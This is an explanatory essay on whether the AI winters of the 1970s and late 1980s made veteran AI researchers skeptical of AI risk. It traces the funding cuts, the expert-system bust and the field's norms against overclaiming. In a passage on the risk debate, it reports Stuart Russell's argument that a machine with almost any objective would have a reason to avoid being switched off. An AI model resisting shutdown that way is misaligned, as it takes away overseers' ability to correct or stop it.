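# AI Winters, Distrust of Hype and the Skepticism of Veteran AI Researchers

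## What does it mean to say that AI winters made veteran researchers skeptical?

An AI winter is a period in which research on artificial intelligence (AI) loses funding, interest and reputation after a period of high expectations. Histories of the field usually count two. The first runs from about 1974 to 1980, though some historians dispute it. The second began in the late 1980s, when companies gave up on expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from hand-written rules. In a discussion on AIhub (2020), the roboticist Oskar von Stryk listed three things people might mean by the term: a cooling of overheated expectations, a drop in funding, or a lack of progress. Steve Hanson, another participant, thought it usually referred to funding. Research can also progress while funding is down. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell dates early work on deep learning, which trains neural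 networks with many layers and is the basis of today's AI, to the second winter.

People who worked in the field during the AI winters are now senior or retired, and some of the best known have little patience with the idea that AI might soon match human beings, or might endanger them. According to a familiar explanation, they heard colleagues promise thinking machines, then saw the promises fail and the funding disappear, and so learned to discount grand claims about AI, including the claim that advanced AI could be a catastrophe. On this account, researchers who arrived with deep learning are more willing to believe such claims because they didn't have that experience.

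This is a causal claim, and a fairly long one. Spelled out, it has four links:

1. A researcher went through a collapse that cost something: a grant, a job, students, standing.
2. The researcher concluded that excessive promises had brought the collapse on.
3. That conclusion set into a lasting distrust of large claims about AI, whoever makes them and whatever the technology. Call this hype aversion.
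4. Hype aversion produces doubt about AI risk today.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Russell, for example, had the exposure but drew a different lesson. He was a young professor at Berkeley when the second boom ended, and his AI course had twenty-five students in 1990, compared with more than nine hundred when he wrote the book. "The AI community learned its lesson," he writes, meaning that researchers had to do their homework by taking up probability, statistics and control theory. That is advice about method, and researchers could follow it without lowering their ambitions.

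The length of the chain also limits how much it could explain. If 80% of the researchers who went through a collapse blamed the promises, 80% of those still distrust large claims decades later, and 80% of those apply that distrust to AI risk, the account would cover only about half of the original group (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). These figures are invented for illustration, and they are generous.

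### Who has offered the account

*Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer 2016) probably gives the most complete published version of this explanation. Vincent Conitzer, then a computer scientist at Duke University, had just attended a large AI conference in Phoenix where the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke about superintelligence, meaning AI that broadly exceeds human abilities. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. At a panel after the talk, Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for AI, got supportive laughs when he observed that Bostrom's talk had contained no data. Conitzer explains this reception through the field's history. Early programs worked on toy problems but did not scale, funding and reputation fell, the cycle repeated, and AI researchers "learned to be careful". Some stopped using the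 term "AI" for their own work. He says this left researchers with a mindset of avoiding at all costs anything "perceived as unsubstantiated hype, or as being outside the realm of science".

Two years earlier, Bostrom (2014) had suggested much the same in one sentence of *Superintelligence*, writing that there "may" be a "residual cultural effect" of the field's history that makes mainstream researchers "reluctant to align themselves with over-grand ambition". Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes how researchers after the winters split the goal of building a mind into separate problems such as vision and speech, until questions about the consequences of success came to seem "distant, even silly".

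The literature on this familiar idea is thin, consisting of an essay, a sentence and a few lines of magazine history. The three writers describe the research community as a whole, and none of them tests the claim or sorts researchers by age. None of them is a veteran either. Bostrom is a philosopher, Khatchadourian is a journalist, and Conitzer finished his doctorate in 2006, so he is reporting a lesson that other people learned. The more specific claim, that older researchers are more skeptical than younger ones because they remember the winters, seems to circulate mostly as an informal remark.

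Bostrom's own evidence doesn't fit that sharper version well. He cites Nils Nilsson, one of the field's old-timers, who complained that a concern for "respectability" had stultified some AI researchers. Nilsson heard them say "let us not risk losing our respectability" and saw them retreat from the goal of human-level intelligence to building useful tools. Bostrom adds that other founders, including Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Patrick Winston, echoed the complaint. So here the people who had been through both downturns were bolder than their successors and criticized them for timidity. If the winters made researchers more cautious, at least some of those affected had not been there at the start.

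Conitzer offers the history as a reason for some of the community's *reluctance to engage* with the superintelligence debate, and Bostrom is also writing about reluctance. Neither argues enough to show that reluctant researchers are also skeptical. A researcher may keep quiet about a possibility because talking about it looks unserious, while privately giving it a fair chance of being true.

Russell is often mentioned in connection with this claim, but he is not really a proponent of it. In *Human Compatible*, he recounts the two collapses and, a few pages later, complains of "denialism" among AI researchers about the chance that their field will succeed, but he does not blame the denialism on the collapses. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article he adapted from the book, he suspects "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against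 what look like attacks on AI. In an earlier conversation, Edge's *Defining Intelligence* (2017), he said that the usual arguments for ignoring the problem fail so plainly that they seem to come from "a defensive reaction". People could have either motive without having seen a winter.

### Doubt about arrival and doubt about danger

The word "skeptic" covers two positions. Capability skepticism is doubt that AI will reach human level soon, or ever. Risk skepticism is doubt that advanced AI would be a grave danger, whenever it comes.

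Human-level AI means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual or economic tasks that people do, though the exact definition varies between surveys. The polls that Bostrom reports asked about a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, set a much higher bar, asking 111 AI experts about systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A person's timeline is their forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, and careful forecasters state it as probabilities. Nilsson, for instance, gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.

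The memory of a winter bears most directly on timelines. People said that machines would soon think, and the machines did not, so one should push the date back. To get from there to risk skepticism takes an extra step, because "it is far off" does not entail "it would be safe". Leaving aside disasters that weaker systems might cause, the relation is

P(catastrophe by year T) = P(human-level AI by T) × P(catastrophe, given human-level AI by T).

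Distrust of grand promises lowers the first factor on the right but gives no reason to change the second. The first factor rises again as T gets later, so someone who moves the expected arrival from 2040 to 2100 has postponed the danger without reducing it.

Russell argues that a danger can need attention now even if it is decades away. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a defense would take. When to start depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long preparation will take. On this view, a veteran who expects human-level AI in 2075 and thinks making it safe would take fifty years of research should have wanted that research under way by 2025. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, made the best-known remark on the other side when he compared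 worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison holds only if preparation would take little time or can safely wait.

Some skeptics argue mainly that human-level AI is far off. "A.I. is eons away," Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford and a pioneer of expert systems, told Khatchadourian, and he called it ridiculous to discuss such things so early. Etzioni told Khatchadourian that much of the disagreement comes down to the time scale people have in mind. Other skeptics argue from the nature of the machines. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has argued that AI systems will not have destructive drives such as self-preservation "unless we build these emotions into them". Russell disagrees because he thinks a machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off. Right or wrong, LeCun's argument doesn't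 depend on when human-level AI arrives, and he could not have learned it from the collapse of the expert-system companies.

Hype aversion can also lead to risk skepticism without affecting a researcher's timeline. A warning that AI could end civilization is itself a very large claim about the power of AI, so someone who has learned to distrust large claims may dismiss it as hype without considering when such AI might arrive. Conitzer's description of the field's mindset fits this explanation better than the one based on timelines. If this explanation is right, memories of AI winters could produce risk skepticism even in a researcher whose timeline is fairly short.

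Field's survey shows that doubt about whether human-level AI is near is only loosely tied to doubt about AI's dangers. Of his respondents, 42% agreed that human-level AI (in his demanding sense) is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures add up to 119%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since one can fear catastrophes from systems well short of that standard. Only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, so the percentages are a poor guide to the whole field, but the overlap is enough to show that a person's timeline doesn't reliably indicate their view of the danger.

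### Three entry groups

Testing this account requires grouping researchers by the booms and slumps they worked through. Veterans are those who began doctoral-level work before 1988 and therefore saw at least one boom end. Slump entrants began between 1988 and 2011, when the boom was already over and AI had low standing. Deep-learning entrants began in 2012 or later, 2012 being the year AlexNet, a neural network for recognizing images, made deep learning famous. These boundaries are rough, since someone who started in 1986 had little time in the field before the second boom ended.

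Comparing only old and young researchers leaves out the most informative group, those who entered the field during a slump. They faced the stigma without having seen the boom or made promises that failed. Bostrom notes that by the time they arrived, "AI" was an unwanted label even among academics and their funders. Shane Legg, who took his doctorate in 2008 and became DeepMind's chief scientist, told TIME that he used to bring up the arrival of human-level AI in conversation to see how people reacted, because many found such talk "completely bonkers".

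If the cause is personal memory of a boom and its collapse, slump entrants should think more like deep-learning entrants than like veterans, and the break should fall around 1988. If the cause is instead a professional norm that supervisors, reviewers and hiring committees hand down, slump entrants should be about as skeptical as veterans, perhaps more so given Nilsson's complaint, and the break should fall around 2012. People can follow such a norm without knowing the history behind it, so this explanation is compatible with Hanson's complaint in the AIhub discussion that people's memories typically go back only two to five years. Von Stryk had also heard of doctoral students asking why they should look back any further.

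### What the account predicts

The generational account commits its holders to at least four expectations.

1. Veterans should give later timelines than people who entered after them, when a survey asks everyone in the same year and with the same definition. If they give similar or earlier dates, there is no generational gap in capability skepticism for the winters to explain.
2. Veterans should bring up the winters when they give their reasons. This is a weak test in both directions, since people often do not know what shaped them, and anybody can reach for the winters as a handy argument. Russell himself is among the experts who, as The Decoder reported in 2025, compared a possible loss of confidence in AI with the winter of the 1980s, and he remains one of the field's most persistent voices on the danger. Mentioning the winters is evidence of memory. It is not evidence of skepticism.
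3. Skepticism should be weaker where nobody felt a winter: in countries, subfields or companies that kept their money, and among people of the same age who came to AI late from some other science. If they are just as doubtful, the collapse was not doing the work.
4. Opinion should break at a particular year of entry. A smooth slope with age would point to something about growing older, or about seniority, that has nothing to do with AI's history. Khatchadourian cites the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's old rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and Clarke meant it for every science.

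Even if veterans were clearly more skeptical than newcomers, the AI winters might not be the reason. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Fortune (2025) that academics and company leaders differ because people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies. If veterans are mostly in universities and newcomers mostly in industry, that sorting alone would look like a generation gap. Selection may also have the opposite effect, because any sample of veterans excludes the researchers whom a winter drove out of AI, and those who stayed may have been the field's firmest believers.

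Skepticism can also come from ordinary technical judgment, which Conitzer discusses alongside the history in the same essay. Researchers had repeatedly seen a special-purpose method pass a supposed test of intelligence, such as championship chess, but prove little use for anything else, and they concluded that the hard problems lay elsewhere. Many also thought that several necessary components were still missing. A researcher can reach that view by reading the papers, even if they have never lost a grant.

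The explanation also depends on newcomers being less skeptical than veterans, and at least one newcomer remembers otherwise. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a researcher who joined the field to catch the deep-learning wave, describes conference conversations around 2016 in which fellow researchers heard that AI might kill everyone, said politely that this was cool, and went back to their own topics. People in the same circles dismissed Russell as outdated, while the leaders of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, played the danger down. The memoir's explanation is that deep learning had long been the underdog and its champions did not want its success spoiled. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns risk more than timelines. But if newcomers in the middle of a boom were nearly as dismissive as the veterans, either the veterans had passed the attitude on or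 it never depended on the winters.

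## What happened to AI funding in the 1970s and late 1980s, and who lived through it?

The funding collapses in AI affected fewer people than the word "winter" suggests, so fewer researchers could have learned from them. Before 1980, the cuts affected machine translation, AI in Britain and, more mildly, a handful of American laboratories. The bust of the late 1980s was much wider, though some countries and subfields did well throughout.

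### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The earliest big cut came eight years before the first winter is usually said to begin, and it affected only machine translation. The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded research on translating foreign documents by computer for about a decade. In 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. In November 1966 the committee told them that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

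*ALPAC*, John Hutchins's (1996) close reading of the ALPAC report, shows that the report's case was mostly about cost. The government had more translators than it needed. One agency kept 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Machine output had to be corrected by hand, and at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division a machine-translated document took 109 days to come back, while outside contractors took at least 65.

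*Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter of the National Academies committee's report, put the government's spending on machine translation and related subjects at "some $20 million" over ten years. Hutchins thinks American research on translation received closer to $12–13 million. The larger total included computer equipment, some linguistics with little bearing on translation, and $59,000 for the committee itself.

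According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and made an interest in the subject "almost shameful". The cut was more gradual than this suggests. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, and the Georgetown project, whose system the committee criticized, had received no funding since 1963. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The advice was to keep studying language by computer, and the National Academies printed with the report a recommendation of $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, more than the roughly $2 million a year that the committee said had gone to translation.

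Two members of the committee, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with its progress. Their doubt came before the funding cut and probably helped cause it. The generational account depends on the cut coming before the doubt.

### Edinburgh and the Lighthill report

Britain's cut in AI funding began with a quarrel among researchers at the University of Edinburgh. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker, started a small research group there in 1963 and persuaded Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins to join him. Michie wanted to build intelligent robots, while the other two hoped that computer models would explain the mind. Jim Howe took over Gregory's group when Gregory left in 1970. In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), he writes that news of the discord reached the researchers' main sponsor, the Science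 Research Council, which responded by asking Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to review the field.

Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI, as John McCarthy noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill later said the job took him thirty-nine days, for which he charged £12.60 a day. He divided the field into three parts and approved of two: practical automation, and computer models of the brain and of psychology. He was scathing about the third, which included most of robotics and was meant to join the other two in a general science of intelligence.

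Lighthill blamed the disappointments partly on the "combinatorial explosion", the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. If a program has ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further ahead. The obstacle was real, and AI researchers knew about it too.

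Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's own papers to argue that the report's origins were less simple than the usual account, in which broken promises prompted it. The council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so the review was less independent than it appeared. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer "quite a strong" one. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, writing that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

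Agar also finds that, throughout his career, Lighthill believed the best research stays close to practical problems. General work on machine intelligence would have failed that test even if nobody had oversold it. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill wrote with some satisfaction that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), which the council published together with comments by other scientists, Lighthill also complained that no part of AI had produced discoveries with the impact its researchers had promised. But British researchers who blamed hype alone for the loss of their grants would have overlooked a departmental feud and Lighthill's views, as a mathematician, on the purpose of science.

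British AI suffered badly in the 1970s, but very few people worked in it. Howe describes a decade-long "massive loss of confidence" in AI among the British academic establishment and uses the phrase "AI Winter" for those years, but he gives no figure for the money lost. At Edinburgh, a university committee recommended in 1974 that AI research continue under a different structure. Michie got a separate unit, Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex, and the new department began teaching undergraduates and developed an influential version of the programming language Prolog. When government money returned in 1983, this department, at the country's leading center for AI, had an academic staff of four.

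### The end of ARPA's informal grants

In the United States, most AI funding came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). In the 1960s, its officials gave large sums to a few groups they knew, without competitive review and without asking for particular results. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a shared-computing project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon University had similar arrangements.

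Two changes ended this. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts became head of ARPA's computing office and gave AI its own formal program, with a budget line that he had to defend. Congress also restricted military support for basic research to work of "direct and apparent" use to the armed forces. The National Research Council dates this law, the Mansfield Amendment, to 1969, while Haigh describes 1973 legislation that explicitly bound ARPA. Both link the change to Vietnam-era worries about the military's hold over universities. Congress would have tightened the terms even if every forecast by AI's founders had come true.

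Disappointment with results played some part in the loss of funding. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech, with another five years planned after that. By the end, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY had come close to meeting the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled in advance exactly how to run the tests, and some of DARPA's managers decided that the program had failed. DARPA did not fund the second five years.

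Sources disagree about how much money the laboratories lost. Colin Garvey wrote in Technology's Stories in 2018 that ARPA began cutting its AI funding once it was clear that the pioneers had made promises they could not keep. Hans Moravec, a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, recalled hearing that DARPA officials meant to teach some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts of two million dollars a year to almost nothing. But the National Research Council found that the flow of money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much". The demand for interim reports and tangible results did grow.

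The council's history doesn't settle the matter, because it relies mainly on published accounts and interviews with leaders of AI centers and uses little from the agencies' own records. The accounts may also be compatible, since total support for the three big centers could have stayed steady while particular projects lost all their funding. That happened to the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which was a separate organization from the university's AI laboratory. Most people at the favored laboratories, though, probably lost freedom more than income.

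### Haigh's case against a first winter

The cuts touched few places, and Haigh thinks the field as a whole did not have a winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. In 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, SIGART had 1,241 members, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of the supposed winter, it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. The ACM itself grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978.

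Other evidence supports this. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference of 1977, and in 1979 American researchers founded a national association. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s.

Haigh attributes the memory of a winter to the people who told the story. The loss of easy ARPA money hurt most at a few famous laboratories, whose staff and graduates gave the keynote lectures and wrote the memoirs. Insider histories by Nils Nilsson, Margaret Boden and Michael Wooldridge follow the rise and fall of government funding, so they make a decade when large grants were scarce look like a bad one for AI as a whole.

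Haigh's SIGART membership figures measure interest in AI, not funding. Membership was cheap enough that someone who had just lost a grant could keep it. Haigh presents the figures as a first step in the analysis, and they can't show that nobody suffered. The insiders also have a point about why the big grants mattered so much. AI needed expensive computers and had nothing to sell, so when one sponsor changed its mind, researchers had nobody else to ask. SIGART's growth also isn't evidence about Edinburgh, so it doesn't undermine Howe's account of British AI.

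The growth matters more to the generational account than the dispute over the name. At least 2,259 of SIGART's 3,500 members in 1978, nearly two-thirds, had not been members in 1973. So most people interested in AI at the end of the 1970s had joined during the "winter", and many would have known the years of lavish funding only from older colleagues' stories.

### Expert systems, boom and bust

The collapse of the late 1980s is undisputed. It followed a boom in expert systems, which Haigh describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, his 2024 column for the same magazine. An expert system consists of a list of rules and an "inference engine" that chains the rules together to reach a conclusion. For example, a rule for assembling computers might be to add a second cabinet if the order includes more disk drives than the first can hold.

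"Knowledge engineers" got the rules by interviewing an expert and writing down candidates. They ran these on test cases, traced each wrong answer back through the rules that had produced it, and asked the expert what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, the method's chief promoter, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. The engine was also reusable. Feigenbaum's group removed the medical rules from Mycin, a program that diagnosed blood infections, leaving a "shell" that others could fill with rules about another subject.

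The standard success story was XCON, a system at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) that turned a customer's order for a VAX computer into a full list of parts and how to put them together. The first version had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Investors and large companies followed. Peter Hart had gone into expert systems after ARPA's money for the SRI robot ran out, and he started a company in 1983. He remembered new companies appearing at about one a week. Two firms that grew out of MIT sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors built to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used.

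Governments joined in, largely out of fear of Japan. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language, and Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States on the threat it posed. Britain responded with the Alvey program and Europe with ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress that it would have direct military uses. One test case was a self-driving land vehicle. The initiative's planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, vision and language were ready for large-scale use and needed only faster hardware.

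The main problem with expert systems was maintenance. Each rule described how a business worked when the rule was written. When the products or practices changed, someone had to find the rules that were now wrong and work out what else depended on them. McCarthy called the systems "brittle" because a small change in the facts could make one useless. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its expert systems. Companies that had bought the software to depend less on scarce experts now had to hire a new kind of expert to maintain it, at wages the boom had driven up, and few could afford to.

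The parts of the boom then failed within a few years of each other. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run Lisp well enough for less money. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of that year and soon moved its computing money toward high-performance numerical machines. Budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed. Many start-ups closed, and Japan's project did not deliver the intelligent machines its rivals had feared. A panel at the 1984 meeting of the national AI association had described almost exactly this sequence as a worst case.

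The late 1980s support the lesson that overselling leads to ruin much better than the 1970s do. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as bold ideas of disputed practicality and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. Databases did what customers needed, and Oracle became one of the most successful companies in the world. The two technologies differed in how well the products worked once customers had them, so veterans who saw the bust up close had good reason to become suspicious of impressive demonstrations.

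### The slump to about 2010

Haigh calls the period that followed a two-decade slump. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still declining. Between 1995 and 2010 no one received the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work in AI.

Daily life in the field was less bleak than those figures suggest. In 1988, when the bust was already under way, a task force on the computing curriculum named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas, and in 1991 the ACM's model curriculum included it among the subjects every student should cover. Haigh studied AI at the University of Manchester in the early 1990s, when it had four AI faculty, a cluster of postdoctoral researchers and funded doctoral students. Expert systems also survived. The National Research Council cites a 1997 review that put the North American market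 at roughly $250 million and the number of stand-alone systems in use at more than 12,000. A professor with a permanent post could have lost prestige and some grant money during the slump but kept their job, while someone at a Lisp-machine company could have become unemployed.

### A map of exposure

The two AI winters affected people unevenly. The table shows how some of the main groups fared in each.

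| Group | 1966 to about 1980 | Late 1980s to about 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation in the US | Lost most government support after 1966 | Past the worst after about twenty lean years |
| MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon | Stricter terms; sources disagree about the size of any cuts | DARPA's retreat from Strategic Computing |
| Other US universities | Rapid growth in interest, little ARPA money to lose | Lower prestige, but a secure place in teaching |
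| Edinburgh | A decade of lost confidence | Strong growth from 1983 onward |
| Expert-system and Lisp-machine companies | Hardly any yet | Widespread failure |
| Speech recognition | Loss of DARPA's follow-on program in 1976 | DARPA support from 1984 into the late 1990s |
| Neural networks | Little money or standing | Revival from the mid-1980s, largely outside the AI label |
| South Korea | No comparable boom to lose | Rising funding and publications into the early 1990s |

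The Edinburgh laboratory's history differs greatly from the standard dates. Under the Alvey program its academic staff rose from four to fifteen, and Howe's history of the years after 1983 describes new degrees, new research centers and about sixty doctoral students, with no second winter. A researcher who spent a whole career there might remember one collapse, in 1973, followed by twenty years of recovery, while an American colleague of the same age might remember years of growth followed by a collapse.

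Speech recognition had almost the opposite history to expert systems. DARPA dropped it in the 1970s and revived it in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing, where it was one of the areas that progressed well. To avoid another argument about whether a system had passed, DARPA and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. By the late 1990s the work had led to commercial dictation software. Speech researchers who lived through both the cut and the revival had seen DARPA give up too early.

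Neural network research slumped at a different time from the rest of AI. The US Navy had paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons, the best known of the early networks, but by the 1970s the leaders of AI favored programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. Patrick Winston's leading textbook of 1977 did not mention neural networks. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, saying that none of the attempts had met "with any degree of success". DARPA launched Strategic Computing that same year, so neural network researchers were out of favor while the rest of AI was well funded.

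When interest in neural networks revived later in the 1980s, researchers pursued them mostly under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, so many of them had little stake in the collapse of expert systems. Their careers might as easily have taught them to distrust experts who declared an approach dead as to distrust hype.

South Korea is the closest thing here to a control group. Haigh reports that AI funding and publications there rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while American AI was shrinking, and he warns that English-language histories have treated AI as almost entirely Anglo-American. A South Korean researcher who began in 1985 counts as a veteran by start date but may have seen no collapse at home, though news of the American one would have reached them.

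### How many veterans could have been burned?

Most of the people who made the early promises and lost the early grants are dead or long retired. Someone who ran a translation project at thirty-five in 1966 would be ninety-five in 2026, and someone who ran an AI laboratory at thirty-five in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, would be eighty-eight. Even a student who began a doctorate at twenty-three that year would be seventy-six.

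SIGART's membership figures give a rough ceiling on the rest. At most 35% of its members in 1978 could have belonged in 1973. Membership kept growing well into the 1980s, and if it only doubled by 1987, the share would fall to about 18%, before any allowance for deaths. Not all members were doctoral researchers, so this is a crude guide, but probably fewer than one in five living veterans were already in the field when Lighthill reported, and many of those worked in places that lost little or no funding.

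The late-1980s bust is the one that could have hurt many veterans, since all of them, by definition, were in the field by then. How many lost a job, a grant or a company is unknown, but judging by the map, the losses seem to have been concentrated in expert systems, Lisp machines and DARPA's more ambitious projects, chiefly in the United States. Many of today's veterans were young at the time. A student who began in 1984 chose AI when employers were competing for anyone with a few months' experience, then looked for a first job around 1989 or 1990, when companies were closing their AI groups. That student, who would be in their mid-sixties today, had probably made no promises to anyone.

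## How did distrust of large claims become a professional norm in AI?

Most AI researchers who distrust grand claims never lost a grant or a company because of one. They must have learned it from colleagues or reached it by their own judgment. Criticism of overclaiming began inside the field, well before the bust of the late 1980s, and at first it concerned sloppy thinking more than money.

### Program names that promised too much

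Drew McDermott (1976) wrote in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* that artificial intelligence "has always been on the border of respectability", and therefore also on the border of "crackpottery". McDermott had just finished his doctorate and was writing in the newsletter of SIGART, the AI interest group whose growth Haigh cites as evidence against a first AI winter. He was proud of the field's willingness to explore weird ideas, which he considered the only way to make progress, but he thought this willingness had weakened researchers' self-discipline.

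McDermott's main target was what he called "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is the name a programmer gives to a piece of code as a reminder of its purpose. The name doesn't change how the code runs, but a researcher who calls a loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether the researcher could persuade anybody that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

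One of McDermott's examples was GPS, a famous early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. By 1976, he wrote, "GPS" was only "a colorless term denoting a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles", but its full name, General Problem Solver, had caused a lot of needless excitement. He thought Newell and Simon should have called it LFGNS, for Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher. The program treated a puzzle as a network of positions connected by legal moves. It compared its current position with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for a move that would reduce it. Anyone could check the duller name against the code, but "General" implied that the program would work on problems nobody had yet tried. Programmers later quoted McDermott's example on the C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* page.

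Paine (2009), in a column also called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, summarizes two other habits that McDermott ridiculed. Some researchers assumed that their difficulties would vanish if the parts of a program could communicate in English. Others built a first version, listed its faults, and then behaved as if they had written the second. This inhibited further research, presumably because few people want to solve a problem that a colleague seems to have solved.

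A researcher could accept all of McDermott's criticism and still expect thinking machines in twenty years. McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes he criticized, and he ended by granting that most AI workers were responsible people who did good work in a difficult field.

Steve Shwartz, a Yale colleague, recalls in *Revisiting AI Meets Natural Stupidity* (2020) that most people in the field appeared to agree with McDermott but kept their terminology. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) extended the complaint to the names of the tests that researchers use to compare systems. If a program beats people on a test named "reading comprehension", newspapers report that computers read better than humans, though the program may have found statistical shortcuts that work only on that test.

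### The 1984 panel

By 1984 money was pouring into expert systems, and the worry had changed. McDermott chaired a panel at that summer's meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. AI Magazine printed the transcript the following year as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues 1985). The speakers were Mitch Waldrop, a reporter for Science; Ron Ohlander of DARPA; Roger Schank of Yale; B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University; and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed XCON.

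Drew McDermott opened by describing a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years. This is one of the few contemporary observations of a generation gap, though it is one man's impression. He then sketched a worst case for 1989. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its autonomous vehicles did not work, Japan's Fifth Generation project would go nowhere, every start-up would fail, and big companies would lose interest. There would be no money for anything connected with AI, and everybody would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter". He did not think this or even a milder version was very likely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

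The panelists disagreed about what would cause a collapse. Schank thought the danger came from large companies, which were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. When those groups disappointed their employers, he expected company presidents to complain to top Defense Department officials. He also admitted that he had overpromised and failed to deliver. Ten years earlier, Eugene Charniak, another AI researcher, had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years.

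Yet Schank complained mainly that expectations were too *low*. He said researchers were building products and giving slick talks when they ought to be doing science on problems that were far from solved.

John McDermott doubted that disappointed people would withdraw their support. They might misjudge which tasks AI could do, how much training its builders needed, how often projects succeeded, or how many mistakes a finished system would make, but he expected them to become better informed and carry on. An audience member objected that the companies with the big money really did have high expectations. The objection looks stronger in hindsight. Companies did stop buying, and the shortage of in-house skills that Haigh describes in Communications of the ACM is close to the misjudgment about training that McDermott described.

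Much, but not all, of the worst case came true. DARPA's vehicle and the Fifth Generation disappointed, but speech recognition did well, and some start-ups survived the bust. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, a paper for the AAAI's 2026 conference, traces four of the best-known expert-system firms. Other companies bought two of them in 1998 and 1999, a third operated until at least 2007, and the fourth sold its assets in 2019. Some research funding also continued, and according to Senator it tended to favor specific applications, such as image understanding and planning, over general approaches to AI. In 1989, the year of McDermott's imagined disaster, a conference for AI programs already in everyday use began with thirty papers.

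Ohlander correctly predicted a "shakeout" among the makers of AI machines and expert systems, but he also expected government funding to hold up. When someone asked about DARPA's cut to speech research in the 1970s, he said he had not been there at the time but had heard that the agency sacrificed the program to newer projects and kept most of its AI funding intact. Although the panel was about the dangers of overpromising, DARPA's representative attributed the cut to politics.

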